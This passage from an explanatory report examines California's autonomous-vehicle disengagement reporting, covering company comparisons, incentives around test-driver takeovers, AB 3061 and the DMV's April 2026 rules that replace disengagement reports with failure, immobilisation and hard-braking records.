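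Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles and then 244 in 157,561, so its miles per disengagement fell from about 2,044 to 646. That fall is too large to be chance if each disengagement was independent of the others. But disengagements often come in clusters, because one software bug or awkward junction can produce dozens, as the overgrown vegetation did on the North Carolina shuttle's route.

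Even a real change has several possible explanations. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets or a new vehicle while preparing for a robotaxi service in San Francisco. It may also have started reporting more kinds of takeover. Templeton suspected that companies above about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to report only the takeovers that mattered for safety, and that companies below it might not be. Nuro fell from above that figure to below it, which is consistent with a change in reporting, but nothing published shows that its reporting changed.

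Zoox's disengagement rate was seven times Waymo's in 2017–2019 but about a third of Waymo's in 2025, when Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles. The 2025 rates don't show that Zoox's cars were safer, because these reports exclude the commercial miles Waymo drives under its deployment permit. Waymo's remaining test miles may involve its newest vehicles, software and locations. A company's reported disengagement rate can rise when it moves its most reliable driving into commercial service.

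### Discretion and pressure on drivers

Companies decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, and some use simulations to do so. Templeton listed eight kinds of disengagement he would count separately, ranging from a driver taking a break to a dangerous error that would have led to contact. He doubted that companies would apply even those categories consistently without audits. The California DMV cautioned in February 2026 that disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

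More seriously, publishing the rate could change how test drivers behave. If investors and journalists rank companies by miles per disengagement, a company has a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over. At 35 mph, the car travels about 51 feet during each extra second of waiting. Templeton wanted companies to tell drivers to disengage "if anything seems at all scary", and worried about penalising them for being cautious. The public reports can't show whether any company has discouraged takeovers, because nothing is recorded when a driver waits and neither a takeover nor a crash follows.

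### The case for keeping the measure

The best argument for disengagement reports is that disengagements are common enough to measure. Nuro had 244 in its 2025 test miles. At Waymo's 2015–2019 crash rate, it would have had two or three crashes in those miles, and a number that small can double or halve by chance. Consumer Watchdog cites a RAND Corporation report that fully autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Regulators have to decide on permits long before a company has driven that far, and the public has few other figures for a small company.

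This argument supports having some frequent, early measure of trouble, but it supports using the disengagement rate only if that rate is related to crashes. The Waymo and Cruise figures give little reason to think it is when comparing companies. The rate may be more useful within one company over a short period, if the vehicles, routes and reporting rules stay the same. A sudden rise would then be a good reason to ask the company what had happened. Consumer Watchdog's warning about Nuro reasonably raises that question, but it is weak evidence that the company's vehicles are unsafe.

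Better definitions would have been an alternative to abolishing disengagement reports. In an earlier rulemaking, AAA's motor clubs urged the California DMV to give companies more direction so that their reports on disengagements and crashes would be more specific and consistent.

### The bill that would have extended reporting

Assembly Member Matt Haney introduced *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) in the California Legislature to extend reporting to commercial service. According to the bill's findings, the DMV stopped collecting data once a company moved to full deployment, and driverless vehicles had recently shut down, blocked intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles.

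The August 2024 version also defined a disengagement more broadly, as any time the automated mode needed to be deactivated, a human needed to intervene, or the technology could not continue driving. For each disengagement, companies would have had to report the coordinates, whether a test driver was aboard, and who initiated it. Collision narratives would have had to cover the 30 seconds before impact, and quarterly reports would have broken down mileage by county, city, and who or what was in control.

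The bill required the date, time and vehicle number for a collision, but its minimum list for a disengagement included none of the three. Their absence could have made it harder to link disengagements to crashes, even though researchers would have known where each disengagement happened to within a few feet.

The bill did not become law, but the department's 2026 rules included several of its other ideas, such as reports on stranded vehicles and on commercial mileage.

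### California's rules since April 2026

The state approved those rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They removed the disengagement report, so the last one covers the year to 30 November 2025. Crash reporting changed immediately, but the California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting. Takeovers in the nearly nine months between the end of the last disengagement report and the start of monthly reporting apparently need not be reported unless a reportable crash followed.

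The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text, replaces the single annual list with several records for test vehicles:

| Record | What companies report | Date, time and coordinates | Vehicle identification number |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a fault prevents the system from driving reliably | Yes | Not listed |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and cannot continue | Yes | Yes |
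| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Yes | Yes |
| Miles | Automated miles for each vehicle every month, separated by type of testing permit | No | Miles given per vehicle |
| Crash | Crashes in California that the June 2025 federal order covers | As on the federal form | As on the federal form |

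If NHTSA rescinds the federal order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version. The rules may still change. The law firm Covington reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action and that state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules.

### Why the department dropped disengagements

The California DMV no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely a system performs. Companies had argued that disengagements were the least directly related to safety of the measures under discussion, because test drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons. The department agreed and said that failures and immobilisations would give it a more accurate picture.

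The point about precautionary takeovers is fair, but the one about routine takeovers is weaker because the old regulation's text never required companies to report them. If companies were reporting many planned switch-offs, the department could have enforced its existing definition.

Under the new definition, a system failure includes any malfunction that degrades or inhibits the system's driving, and the company has to judge whether a hesitant turn or a late reaction to a cyclist qualifies. The company has a reason to judge leniently, because if it wants to expand its driverless testing, it must report its failures from the previous year in its application.

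One provision requires companies to report every such failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened. Waymo could therefore no longer leave one out because its simulator showed no harm, as Khan and colleagues say it did with disengagements.

The braking threshold was another compromise. The department restricted the record to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, and because reporting many harmless events might mislead the public. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), supported the measure as a leading indicator of crash risk, but recognised that a hard stop can be either excellent driving or a late correction of the system's own mistake. It objected to the 35 mph cutoff, which excludes most of the city's streets.

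That objection matters for these crashes because rear-end collisions made up 62% of Song and colleagues' sample, and many of the 168 crashes happened in San Francisco, where the new record will leave out most braking. The record also covers only braking by the system, so it excludes hard braking by a test driver who has taken over.

SFMTA also asked for mileage by county and large city, but the final rules don't require it. Nobody will be able to adjust a company's crash rate for how much it drives in San Francisco, so the new data will have the same problem as the comparison of Waymo and Cruise.

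### Whether linking will be easier

Matching should be much easier for the events that remain in the records. A researcher can look for a system failure in one of the same company's cars in the minute before a crash and within about a quarter of a mile of it. Coordinates with four decimal places locate an event to within roughly 36 feet. The missing vehicle number will rarely matter, because two cars from one company seldom fail at the same place in the same minute. Monthly filing also removes most of the wait for the matching disengagement record.

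The state has made the records easier to link, but there will be far fewer takeovers to match with crashes. In Song and colleagues' sample, most disengagements before crashes were precautionary or prompted by reckless road users, not caused by system faults. A strict reading of the new definition would exclude nearly all of these. Companies might still report some, since the definition allows "actions of other road users" as a cause of a system failure.

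California's crash records now also leave out many minor crashes in which someone else hits the test car, so a company's crash rate may fall in 2026 even if its cars drive no better. The crashes still recorded should reflect the driving system's behaviour more closely, but there will be fewer of them, so comparisons between companies will be less precise.

Outsiders will also depend on what the department publishes, because matching a disengagement to a crash requires an exact time and place. Companies submit the full federal report to the state but can mark parts of it as confidential.

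After a crash, the department itself can ask for the sensor data, camera footage and driving commands from the previous 30 seconds, which is much of what it would need to replay the takeover. However, the rule requiring companies to store 30 seconds of sensor data applies to collisions "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". Taken literally, it doesn't cover a crash half a second after the test driver takes the wheel.
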